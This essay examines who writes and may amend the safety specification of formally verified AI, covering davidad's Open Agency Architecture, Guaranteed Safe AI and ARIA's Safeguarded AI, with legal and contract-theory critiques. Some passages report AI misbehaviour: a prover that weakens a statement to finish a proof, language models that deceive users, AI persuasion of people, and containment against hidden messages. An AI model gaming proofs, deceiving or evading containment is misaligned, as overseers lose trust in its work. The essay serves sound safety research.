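# Who writes the safety specification for formally verified AI, and how it could become entrenched

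## What a proof of safety guarantees and what it leaves to the authors

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects of an AI system are acceptable, often with a limit on the probability of harm. Some AI safety researchers want developers to deploy powerful AI only with a proof that it meets such a specification. A few also propose using such a system to protect the world from other, more dangerous AI. The proof shows that the system meets the written specification, but it does not limit who writes the specification or who may change it afterwards. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

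In 2022, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by David Dalrymple (writing as davidad), asked what sort of AI could help people ethically end the acute risk period without adding risks that leave the world worse off. Supporters of the proposal use that term for the years in which someone could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. The Open Agency Architecture is a first answer, a design that separates modelling, planning and action. AI services build a model of the world that human experts can read and correct. Other services, called elicitors, help human stakeholders express what they want in the model's formal language. A planner then searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and a checker must prove the policy safe relative to the model. The stakeholders then review the policy and decide whether to deploy it, perhaps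 by a weighted vote. The post contains no rule for picking the stakeholders or setting the weights.

The specification in this plan can cover only part of what people value. Davidad hopes for a set of understandable features of the world's future such that keeping all of them near zero makes human survival very likely. The formal property would limit the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living.

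Davidad later marked the post as largely outdated and carried the work into Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme has since shifted its focus to tools for verifying software and infrastructure. In its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), programme director Nora Ammann wrote that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeeper" systems had become less likely. A verified system to get the world through the acute risk period remains a proposal.

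*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the most complete account of the theory and a common name for a family of such designs. A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings and how its actions affect them. The safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, ideally a proof that outsiders can check.

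### What the verifier establishes

Call the AI system S, the specification φ and the world model M. M is usually a set of models, because its builders do not know all the odds and prefer to cover a range of possibilities. In the simplest case φ is a condition that any course of events either meets or fails, and the verifier establishes this:

Pr(φ holds, given S and m) ≥ 1 − ε, for every model m in M

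This means that whichever model in the set is the true one, the system breaks the specification with probability at most ε. Dalrymple and colleagues define the general case a little more loosely. Their specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a "permissible set".

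Somebody writes φ, M and ε, and somebody supplies S. A prover, which may itself be an AI that nobody trusts, searches for a proof that the inequality follows from the descriptions of S and M. A small checking program then tests every step of the proof. Because the checker is independent of the prover, an unreliable prover can only waste time. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that it doesn't matter if language models hallucinate, because the checker rejects a bad proof and the model has to try again.

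A proof is stronger than a test result because it covers every situation in the model, while testers can only examine the situations they think of. AI safety researchers worry about systems that learn the wrong goal, or that behave well only while someone is watching, and davidad argues that a proof would exclude the resulting misbehaviour whatever its cause.

But the proof holds only relative to the world model, and if that model is even slightly unreliable, a flawless proof can give weak assurance about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, and that S provably meets φ over n steps. One should then expect S to meet φ in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a thousand and n is 1,000, that lower bound is about 37 percent.

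Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its specification, from validation, which is the judgment whether the specification requires the right thing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a toy program that passes the first but should fail the second. The program should return the largest number in a list, but the condition named MaxCorrect in its specification only requires a result that is not negative. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0, and the proof that it meets its specification is still valid.

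Validation is easy in that example because everybody agrees on what "largest" means, but people disagree about how much risk is tolerable and who should bear it. Validating a worldwide safety specification is therefore partly a factual question (would this rule really prevent the catastrophe?) and partly a political one. Verification doesn't settle either question, because a system can pass whether its specification is wise, careless or self-serving.

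The statement above also has no symbol for the person or body that wrote φ, or for the procedure by which anyone may replace it. It contains only S, φ, M and ε. The full formal definition in the 2024 paper is a tuple of policy, world model, specification and verifier. The informal version adds that the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The formal definition doesn't include that condition, so a dictator's specification can satisfy it as well as a parliament's.

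### A licence rule that the same proof always supports

A system for ending the acute risk period might plausibly enforce the rule that no training run above size T proceeds unless it is on list L. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and its size is roughly the amount of computing it uses. The deployer, meaning the company, state or coalition that put the system into operation, keeps L. Dalrymple and colleagues include a similar system among their sample applications, an AI that manages data centres, keeps unauthorised programs off the machines and respects legal caps on computing.

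Written as a specification, the rule is that for every run r and every time t, if r receives computing power at t and r is larger than T, then r is on L at t. Suppose the system uses a gate to control access to the chips. Before releasing any computing power, the gate measures the run and checks whether it is on L. It opens if the run is no larger than T or is on L, and otherwise stays shut.

The gate opens only if a run is small enough, in which case the rule does not apply to it, or if the run is on the list, in which case it satisfies the rule. So the rule always holds. Most of the difficulty is in the world model, which has to include every large cluster of chips, ways of disguising a run's size, and attempts to split one big run into many small ones. But the same proof holds for every value of T and every list L.

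The deployer can change who may build AI by editing L or T, and the certificate remains exactly as valid as before. If L is empty, the rule bans all large training runs. If L contains only the deployer's own projects, the rule creates a monopoly. If L is open to anyone who passes a published audit, the rule is something like an ordinary licensing regime. The deployer can also remove a rival from L, which bars it from building large models by the next day, or cut T by a factor of a thousand, so that university groups that never needed permission now do.

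Writing the names on L into the specification itself only partly closes the gap. The old certificate would no longer cover a changed list, but the argument is the same for every list, so the deployer could issue a new certificate with almost no work. A better repair is to put rules for changing the list in the specification, for instance that a name leaves L only when five of nine designated bodies sign. A verifier can prove that the gate obeys such a condition, and the proof then does constrain the deployer. However, someone still has to choose the nine bodies, and someone may still be able to replace the specification that lists them. Formal methods can enforce an existing amendment procedure but cannot supply one, and the definition of Guaranteed Safe AI does not require one.

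### Where an author's choice enters

The list is the most visible place where an author exercises judgment. The others are easier to overlook, and the first is the choice of predicates, the basic terms of the specification. An author must decide, for example, whether further training of a finished model counts as a training run, and whether "size" means arithmetic operations, electricity or money. Each decision changes which projects the rule covers. For concepts too vague to define by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications in which a neural network has learned to recognise the concept. Whoever chose the training examples is then partly an author of the specification.

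At least two thresholds also have to be set. T determines which runs need permission, and ε determines how much risk of failure the deployer may impose on everyone else. Neither is a technical constant. As Ammann writes in the ARIA thesis, specifications embody choices about acceptable risk and trade-offs between competing preferences.

Many specifications forbid harm, which has to be measured against a baseline. In the definition that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch, an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a "default utility" and some alternative action would have led to a better one. The default is an input to the calculation. Suppose the deployer refuses a laboratory's training run, and the laboratory's situation scores 0.4 after a refusal and 0.7 after a permission. If the default is 0.6, perhaps because laboratories have normally been free to train what they like,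 the refusal is a harm. If the default is 0.3, because the specification's author takes a world without large training runs as normal, the same refusal harms nobody, even though the facts are identical. Davidad's proposal contains a similar choice of baseline. During an initial period, while the system builds infrastructure on a planetary scale, only the difference made by its own actions would count towards its safety score.

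The time horizon matters because a ten-year guarantee does not cover a harm that occurs in the eleventh year. An author can also use the horizon as an expiry date for the system's powers. The right to amend φ overrides all the other choices, because whoever holds it can reset the predicates, thresholds, baseline and lists at will, even after everyone else has come to rely on the system.

Formal specification has the advantage of putting choices about risk and permission in writing. An AI trained in the usual way also embodies such choices, but they are scattered through its training data, where outsiders can hardly find them. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a written specification makes democratic oversight easier because regulators and the public can read its assumptions and dispute them. This is a fair point about φ but less clearly true of L, because a deployer can publish the rule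 and keep the list secret without affecting the proof. Even people who can read a rule may have no power to change it.

### Cheaper proofs move trust onto the specification

Bugs found in verified software give some idea of where errors remain when the proof itself is sound. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which coordinates several computers. Over more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two of those could make the tools accept incorrect programs. The other two were in specifications. IronFleet's, for example, did not require the system to carry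 out each request exactly once, and a duplicated network packet was enough to expose the omission.

Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for bugs in the verified protocols and found none, although unverified systems of this type have many. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the result is evidence that proof prevents such bugs, and it narrows the remaining danger to a few hundred lines of assumptions and connecting code.

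Something similar happened in 2026 with SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly. Two teams had proved 62 of its machine instructions sound against the official description of the RISC-V processor design. A standard test suite then exposed a fault in one of the 62, a jump instruction. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), written for the Ethereum Foundation, explains that the official description sets the last bit of the jump address to zero, a step SP1 skipped. The theorem was still true, because it was proved under the assumption that the address was already a multiple of four, which excluded the cases in which the fault appears. As Gunton writes, "Every hypothesis is a place where the proof's coverage ends and trust begins." Gunton expects the fault's practical effect to be limited.

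Proving properties of software now takes much less human work. Experts took years to verify seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). No person will read them or needs to, because a proof-checking program verifies them.

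Claude proved a more modest property than the number of lines suggests. According to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), programs built from the libraries' existing tests are guaranteed to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment. This property is valuable, but it is nearly the same for every library. Proof became easy in a case where the specification took almost no work to write, because nobody had to settle what each library is for. A library that returns a wrong answer still meets the specification unless an assertion catches the mistake.

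Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. The theorem fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on what it means for more than three centuries, whereas no safety specification for a powerful AI is both that short and that well agreed.

Ammann writes of ARIA's programme that, as proof scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore pays for research on how people can write and audit specifications, as well as for better provers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, reach the same conclusion from commercial practice at a verification company. They say no proof checker can establish whether the formal model matches the real program or whether the specification captures what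 people want.

An obvious response is to have AI write the specifications too, but the results so far are mixed. Using Claude Opus 4.7, Vempaty and colleagues reran an earlier research method in which a language model writes programs together with material for a verifier. On one standard set of tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the samples, but only 1.9 percent of those had a proof tied to any condition defined in the specification, and 94.7 percent stated no condition on the program's result at all. The method's designers had never asked for such conditions, so this mainly shows how little "verified" can mean without them. More worryingly, the researchers' own system does require proofs to be tied to the specification, yet between 11 and 15 percent of the programs it verified still failed hidden tests.

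Some errors look more like evasion. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI that had to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The AI declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, including the false conclusion. Tolmach and Klaus note that an AI agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement. So when an AI drafts a safety specification, somebody has to check its choices, just as they would check a human author's.

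The software cases show that errors concentrate in the specification and its assumptions as proof improves. But the bugs in these studies were accidents, and once researchers reported them, nearly everyone involved wanted them fixed. So the studies offer no evidence of what a deployer would do with a specification it could rewrite to its own advantage. That evidence has to come from law and politics.

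People disagree about how many political questions a safety specification settles. Some argue that it can be narrow enough to forbid only catastrophe, leaving nearly all political questions open. Critics reply that no such specification exists, because any choice of thresholds, baselines and lists already determines who holds power and who bears risk. Others accept that a specification settles some questions, and defend making certain rules hard to change because a safety rule protects nobody if every new holder of power can rewrite it.

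## The case that a narrow specification leaves politics open

People who disagree about religion, taxation and the upbringing of children nearly all want humanity to survive. A system that prevented only extinction and comparable disasters could therefore serve them all and leave them to settle their other disputes. Davidad's Open Agency Architecture relies on this idea, which he calls the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions).

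The hypothesis combines two claims about a set of understandable features. The first is that keeping them all near zero over a finite period would make existential safety very likely, meaning that humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses its prospects. The second is that technology within reach of existing science could keep them near zero. Each feature an author adds makes the first claim more likely to hold but the second less likely, because the whole set becomes harder to keep near zero.

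Davidad wants the features together to express a property Q that lies between two others. *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* (2023), a collection of his statements that he endorsed, gives the relation, which in plainer words is:

all principles humanity would endorse after ideal reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ humanity survives

If the first arrow holds, people who accept Q give up nothing they would still want after thinking everything through, and they can keep arguing about whatever Q leaves out. Davidad compares Q with law, which he thinks has greatly reduced bad things by drawing formal bright lines around those that are definitely bad. Legislators, for example, can forbid murder without first deciding what makes a good life.

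He gave a more everyday analogy to Kolly and Segerie, whose *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023) explains the design for a wider audience. You can protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. The limit applies equally to Bach and techno. But it works because loudness is almost the only way music can damage hearing, and nobody has shown that global catastrophe has so few possible causes. A critic writing in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubts that any finite list of rules would ensure existential safety, and thinks that following one could well lead to a dystopia.

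### Harm as the crossing of a boundary

Davidad hopes to build most of Q from one concept, the boundary between a person and the rest of the world. Many of the worst things that happen to people involve something forcing its way across that boundary, as a bullet or a virus does. If a formal definition could pick out such boundaries, a specification could forbid an AI to cross them and would not have to list every kind of injury.

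The mathematical tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning more about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside:

Pr(inside, outside | blanket) = Pr(inside | blanket) × Pr(outside | blanket)

A cell's membrane is roughly such a blanket, and so are a person's skin and senses. When something outside affects the inside without passing through the blanket, the equation fails, and the size of the failure is a natural measure of the intrusion. In October 2022, the researcher Andrew Critch published a version for systems that change over time, according to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*.

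Davidad also sketched what a system built on this idea would try to achieve. He imagined a "night watchman" for the time after the acute risk period, an AI strong enough to stop its citizens from going to war, which would do nothing beyond providing basic security. Let bᵢ be zero if nobody violates citizen i's boundaries and negative otherwise, and let rᵢ be zero if the citizen has a baseline share of natural resources and negative if not. The night watchman's score is then:

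U = the lowest value of bᵢ or rᵢ among all citizens

If a million people score 0 and one scores −3, U is −3, however much the million have gained from that person's injury. Once everybody is at zero, the night watchman has nothing left to improve. It is indifferent between a monarchy and a republic, or high taxes and low ones, as long as neither pushes anyone below zero. This is the clearest formal meaning anyone has given to the claim that a safety specification can leave politics open. Even here, the indifference is incomplete, because somebody must decide what share of natural resources counts as the baseline.

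Boundaries would cover violence and pandemics, which come from outside the body. They would not cover cancer, because a tumour grows inside the boundary and a system that removed it would have to cross the boundary it is supposed to protect. Kolly and Segerie report that Davidad accepts this gap because the aim is survival, not good health. But the same protection could block an operation the patient wants. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he gives the example of an overzealous protector that stops a surgeon's blade from piercing the skin. People would need formal procedures for consenting to a crossing, and he wrote that he did not see how to work out the mathematics.

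He agreed in the same dialogue that boundaries are not sufficient for safety. An author would have to specify clean air, clean water and a few other conditions separately. The existing definition also relied on a single clock ticking in steps for the whole world, which he called clearly inadequate. A reader added questions where more than one boundary is possible and somebody has to choose: when a fetus acquires its own, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much alcohol one person may give another.

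The published work of 2022 to 2024 contains a definition and a list of its gaps. To use the definition, a verifier would also need a world model in which to locate the people and their boundaries. In July 2026, davidad said in the podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening*, on The Cognitive Revolution, that the theory behind such models was on schedule. He expected useful tools at the end of 2027 but said there was nothing yet for anyone to try. About two years after the 2023 explanation, one of the explanation's two authors reviewed the project and gave the complete lack of prototypes as the main reason not to recommend such designs more widely to policymakers.

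### A stopgap that people can withdraw

Davidad agrees that a specification omitting most of what people value would be a poor permanent constitution. In 2022 he described the design as a compromise forced by short timelines, and conceded that it avoids the problem of building something humanity would be happy to "defer to forever". People would later need a more ambitious way of teaching AI what is worth wanting. Davidad's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) calls the interim aim "de-pessimizing", which means specifying the absence of catastrophe, perhaps with a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, to gain time to work on the rest.

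The plan includes ways to withdraw a policy. Kolly and Segerie explain that operators can delete the top-level policy and redo the modelling, specification and proof, and that policies would also stop at a set time. They add that deletion is a remedy for bugs, not for an AI that has turned against its makers, a possibility the proof is supposed to rule out beforehand.

It is less clear how long the stopgap must last. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad was optimistic about finding conditions that would ensure safety for a few weeks, until someone discovered a better solution. Yet his 2022 post suggested that the founding coalition might let the top-level policy run for decades. Kolly and Segerie thought it could be risky to rely on a partial solution for that long. An omission that hardly matters over a few weeks could shape a generation's lives if it lasts for decades. Another reader of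 their account pointed out that the proposal would not let AI safely automate safety research, and therefore took it to be a stable end state. If the system cannot help find its own replacement, people have to find one at human speed.

Withdrawal also depends on people still being able to decide on it. *A list of core AI safety problems* says that humans can change course periodically if the specification is good enough to keep most of them "physically and mentally intact". The mental part is harder to specify. Joe Collman, an AI safety researcher who questioned davidad after the 2024 paper on Guaranteed Safe AI appeared, asked what specification would let a person's ideas change radically without letting the person be driven insane. Collman argued that boundaries do not help because good and bad influences enter the mind by the same route.

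Davidad answered that, until someone solves the larger problem of aligning AI with human values, the most capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals that people agreed on in advance. Collman replied that this would still allow a malicious superintelligence to manipulate people indirectly, which is not the assurance one expects from something called "guaranteed safe".

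A reader of davidad's 2023 list raised a similar worry, that AI persuasion might leave everyone effectively insane and that nobody can define wrongful persuasion without first settling what human values are. Davidad replied that the contained AI would submit only a policy and a proof, so it would have no chance to argue about values. People would have those arguments while drafting the specification, with the help of AI no smarter than they are. The world model would also be deliberately agnostic about how humans behave, so that a planner could not work out which words would persuade them. But he admitted that someone could replace this agnosticism with a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language, and that the resulting policy would probably try to persuade people. He classed this as misuse, to be prevented by controls on computing power. Protecting people's freedom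 to change their minds therefore depends on whoever controls the world model, and a proof does not protect against misuse by that person.

### Paralysis and the least-harmful path

Collman's broader objection was that no version of the specification seemed both sufficient and achievable. One cautious way to handle an uncertain specification is to require the system to satisfy many candidate specifications at once. Collman expected this to lead to paralysis, with the system either doing nothing, because every action breaks some candidate rule, or holding the world on some "least-harmful path". That path might be unpleasant, because the candidates describe what is safe, not what is desirable. For instance, if war became less likely when people travelled less, a system that only minimises harm would have a reason to keep them at home.

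If that happened, the specification would not leave politics open, even though none of its clauses mentioned politics. Davidad agreed that the approach was most likely to fail by doing nothing. In response to the other half of the objection, he said the objective can penalise a system for narrowing the future more than safety requires.

Take the range of futures that might occur without the system and strike out those in which the goal is not met. What remains, with its probabilities scaled up to add to one, is the target. The system should make the actual range of outcomes as close to it as possible:

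minimise D(outcomes if the system acts ‖ outcomes given that the goal is met)

Here D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Imagine ten equally likely futures, one of them catastrophic. Without the catastrophe, nine remain, each with probability 1/9. A system that averts the catastrophe and otherwise leaves events alone matches this target exactly, so D is zero. A system that forces the world into whichever of the nine looks safest also averts the catastrophe, but its D is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. The objective therefore favours the first system, though both are equally safe.

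This answers the worry about a locked path, if builders can compute such an objective for the real world. Collman replied that it is "a two-edged sword". Many outcomes that people want to be very likely are in no safety specification, and a system that avoids narrowing the future will not secure them either. If three of the nine surviving futures are tyrannies, the ideal system leaves the chance of tyranny at one in three.

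The target is not neutral between political systems either. Suppose that half of all futures have loose control of AI and half have tight control, and that catastrophe occurs in 40 percent of the former and 10 percent of the latter. If the catastrophic futures are removed, 60 percent of those remaining have tight control. Even a perfect system would then move the world towards tight control, and under the objective this would not count as needless narrowing. Defenders can say that safety favours some institutions over others, but then the specification also favours those institutions, in proportion to the danger.

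*A list of core AI safety problems* contains an earlier set of devices for the same purpose. A system that maximises its probability of success can nearly always become slightly more certain by gaining power, so davidad would cap the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98 percent. He would also penalise departures from the course the world would take if no powerful AI acted. That penalty alone might lead the system to force events to follow the predicted course. The agnosticism about human behaviour also helps here, because a system that cannot predict what people would have done can best limit its departure from that unknown course by leaving them alone. A reader asked how to define "departure" so that this works, given that any large action changes countless later events. A workable definition would have to distinguish changing people's circumstances from interfering with their choices,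 which lawyers and philosophers also find difficult.

### Easy to specify, or enough to end the danger

Davidad granted that paralysis was likely but pointed to valuable tasks that would avoid it. For example, one could probably write a specification for robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly altering existing buildings, and that speak to people only from a highly structured script. But he conceded that such tasks might not be enough to end the acute risk period.

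Solar panels do nothing to stop anyone from building a catastrophic AI. A system that could prevent this would have to find out what other people are building and block some of it, and its specification would have to distinguish legitimate prevention from coercion. This creates a dilemma for the narrow argument, because tasks are easiest to specify when they do not involve human conflict, but the acute risk period is a conflict over who may build what.

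In a July 2026 interview, Davidad described asking a contained superintelligence only for answers that are provably unique. To get a design for a protective mask, for example, a user would fix its cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps fifty ranked tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible surface, until only one design qualified. The AI could then give the right answer or refuse, but it could not hide a message in the design. Davidad called the restriction severe, but guessed that tasks of this kind produce between 5 and 12 percent of GDP.

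Verifying AI for many narrow tasks might still be enough to make society safer. Nora Ammann, replying to critics of Guaranteed Safe AI, argued that verified systems for particular domains could together have a wide reach. Securing power grids and software would leave both rogue humans and rogue AI with fewer ways to do serious damage. Davidad made a similar case for factories proved to produce only masks, which could be built around the world as a defence against engineered disease. On this view nobody has to police every laboratory, because society becomes harder to destroy. This is the most attractive way out of the dilemma, because specifying what a mask factory may produce gives nobody power over others. But it changes the goal from ending the danger to surviving it. Critics also complain that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the method is feasible, but cite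 the most dangerous AI to show why it matters.

Ammann also responded to the objection that nobody can write a good enough safety specification. She replied that writers can mark which states of a particular system are acceptable to enter, and specify its useful work separately, without describing human preferences as a whole. They also don't always need a full definition of safety. In one engineering design, a capable but untrusted controller may act only while a simpler backup controller could still return the system to a safe state. The verifier then has to check only a couple of steps ahead.

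Falling back to a safe state works well where engineers agree on what that state is, as they do for a power grid. But a system that decides who may build AI has no fallback that everyone accepts. Letting all laboratories proceed may be the danger the system is meant to prevent, and stopping them all is a drastic use of power.

One of Ammann's examples shows that caution has drawbacks even in a technical field. One could guarantee that a virus cannot infect humans, without simulating a whole body, by checking every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. This rule would catch the dangerous cases, but it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. Somebody has to decide whether the added safety justifies losing those therapies, and the patients who need them may disagree with everyone else.

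A limit on large training runs seems to escape the dilemma because it is short and aimed at the danger itself, but it is narrow only in its wording, since it governs every large AI developer on Earth. Such thresholds appear in davidad's 2023 list, where they apply effectively worldwide to keep someone else from deploying an unsafe superintelligence first.

### Davidad's change of mind

Davidad no longer expects this plan to get the world safely through the dangerous years, but his view of the world has changed more than his confidence in the plan's engineering. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), he and the agency still said their conviction in the vision was unchanged, even as the programme turned to general verification tools. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as water systems and air traffic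 control.

The larger change came in January 2026, when davidad cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. As he and Vals discuss in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (2026), he now thought that ordinary AI development would probably lead to systems able to end the acute risk period in a broadly acceptable way, though he still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. In Alfour and davidad's *Is there a natural abstraction of good?* (2026), he said that recent language models had grasped what it means to be good. Gabriel Alfour denied that either humans or models had discovered this, and said that the models regularly lied to him. Davidad agreed that they often try to deceive their users.

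He then handed the Safeguarded AI programme to Ammann and became a technical adviser, a change that ARIA (2026) reported in April. In the July interview he still thought it technically possible to contain a superintelligence and get useful work from it, if people could reliably audit the specification. But he had given up the premise that every developer with enough computing power would agree to use such a method. He thought China's effort to make its own advanced chips had removed the incentive for a joint slowdown. He now expects some rogue AI to appear, and wants verification tools to help well-behaved AI systems prove things to one another and form a defensive coalition.

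Neither reason is evidence against the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. A short list of features might be sufficient even if governments refuse to adopt it, and trustworthy models would make the list less necessary without making the hypothesis false. But his new position changes who can revise the rules. In the 2022 plan, human stakeholders review each policy and can replace it. In the dialogue with Vals, he said that language models should receive values only together with a mechanism for revising those values, even against their creators' opinions, and that he did not want recognisably human systems to keep control of the far future. Anyone who favours a narrow specification because it keeps the future open to human politics can still use his arguments, but can no longer assume that he shares that aim.

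## The case that every such specification settles political questions

Critics argue that a rule can settle a political dispute without naming it, so a narrow specification may not avoid politics by leaving it unmentioned, as its defenders hope. They reason that a formal rule needs exact terms, and that whoever makes a term exact resolves disputes that ordinary language leaves open. Once a system acts on those terms automatically, they argue, people lose later chances to reopen those disputes.

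This argument draws on legal theory, the economics of contracts and AI ethics. That work is mostly about benefits offices, employers and everyday machine learning, so the comparison with a safety specification is closer in some cases than in others.

### Exact terms and a frozen future

*Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) studies legal rules and policies written as computer code, such as a contract that raises a driver's insurance premium when the car detects fatigue, or a benefits system that stops payments to anyone it flags as a probable fraudster. In both cases, somebody set the threshold in advance.

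Computers work by deduction (if this, then that), which fails unless it is clear what each term covers. The programmer therefore has to remove any ambiguity first, which Hildebrandt points out is already an act of interpretation. Much of the law relies on words such as "reasonable" and "good faith", whose meaning people will always dispute. With such words, a court can fit an old rule to a case that nobody foresaw.

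With written law, a legislature enacts a rule, officials apply it and an independent court makes the final decision on what it means. Code combines these steps "into one stroke", in Hildebrandt's phrase, because the programmer's reading of the rule is also its application. Code "freezes" the future because the rule keeps the meaning its author gave it, even in circumstances the author never imagined. The author can add exceptions, but each exception is another exact rule, and there will always be circumstances the list doesn't cover. *Is code destined to supersede law?* places Hildebrandt in a small school of legal theorists who share this worry, one of whom thinks technology could be a "game-ender" for law.

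The licence rule for large training runs shows how this could happen to a safety specification. Suppose its author defines a training run as a continuous computation on one cluster of chips. Some years later, developers find that they get stronger models by letting thousands of copies of a finished model write lessons for one another. A court could consider the rule's purpose when deciding whether it covers the new method, but the gate can only check whether the computation matches the definition. If it doesn't match, the gate opens for everyone who uses the new method. If the author had chosen a broader definition, the gate might stay shut for hospitals and universities as well. In either case, the author's choice of definition would have decided who may build AI before anyone knew the question would arise.

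Hildebrandt doubts that machine learning would add much flexibility, even if a neural network recognises the difficult concepts, as Dalrymple and colleagues allow. Somebody still has to decide in advance which output triggers which response. The power to interpret moves to the people who choose which features the network detects, and partly to the low-paid workers who label its examples and may misunderstand them. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider having an opaque AI interpret a specification written in ordinary language. This would keep words that are open to interpretation, but it ranks third from the bottom on their eight-level safety scale, on which guarantees get stronger as the wording gets more exact.

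More research will not always find the right definition. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, explain why with the puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed. Some philosophers think there is an exact number of grains that nobody knows. Others think there is no fact to discover, or that the answer depends on what a given community has agreed to call a heap. According to Dobbe and colleagues, AI alignment researchers tend to treat safety in the first way, as a hidden quantity that a machine could learn from enough data about human preferences. If people have no shared standard, the data cannot reveal one, and somebody has to decide what the standard will be.

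Dobbe and colleagues call these decisions hard choices, a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A hard choice is one between options that are "on a par", meaning that they matter about equally but in such different ways that neither is better, nor are they exactly equal. Chang had one person's decisions in mind, but Dobbe and colleagues argue that such a choice is political when it involves many people with different interests and unequal power.

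Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague and that people sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed. As a remedy, they suggest using several specifications or a probability distribution over them. A distribution suits a disputed fact, but some disputes are about what counts as harm. Suppose people disagree about whether refusing a laboratory a licence harms it, and the system may not act if the probability of harm exceeds 5 percent. If the specification's writers give a weight of 40 percent to the version that counts a refusal as harm, the system can never refuse a licence. If they give it 4 percent, the system can refuse every laboratory. No experiment could show which weight is correct, so whoever sets the weight decides the dispute.

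Hildebrandt's comparison fits best when the system decides what people may do, as the licence gate does. It is much weaker for a controller that keeps a power grid's voltage within limits, because engineers already agree on those limits and nobody would challenge them in court.

### What contracts leave to courts

Economists have long known that nobody can write down everything they want from somebody else. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this to AI. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts fall far short of this. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because the parties presumably don't mean it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

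Some gaps in contracts are oversights. Others exist because thinking of every case would take too much effort or because no court could check whether a condition was met. Parties also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more or to let a third party decide. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models and likewise calls complete contracts infeasible.

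People manage with incomplete contracts because courts and customs fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who earns a fixed sum for each box carried across a room. When a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, knowing that breaking it would bring a bill, a bad reputation or at least some guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over.

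A rule against breaking things would not be enough. The boxes might contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, in which case breaking the vase wouldn't matter. Or those patients might believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a robust solution to alignment has to draw on norms and institutions outside the machine's objective.

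A formal specification allows anything its author forgot to forbid, and the verifier will certify a system that does it. When a contract has a similar gap, the question stays open and a court can answer it later.

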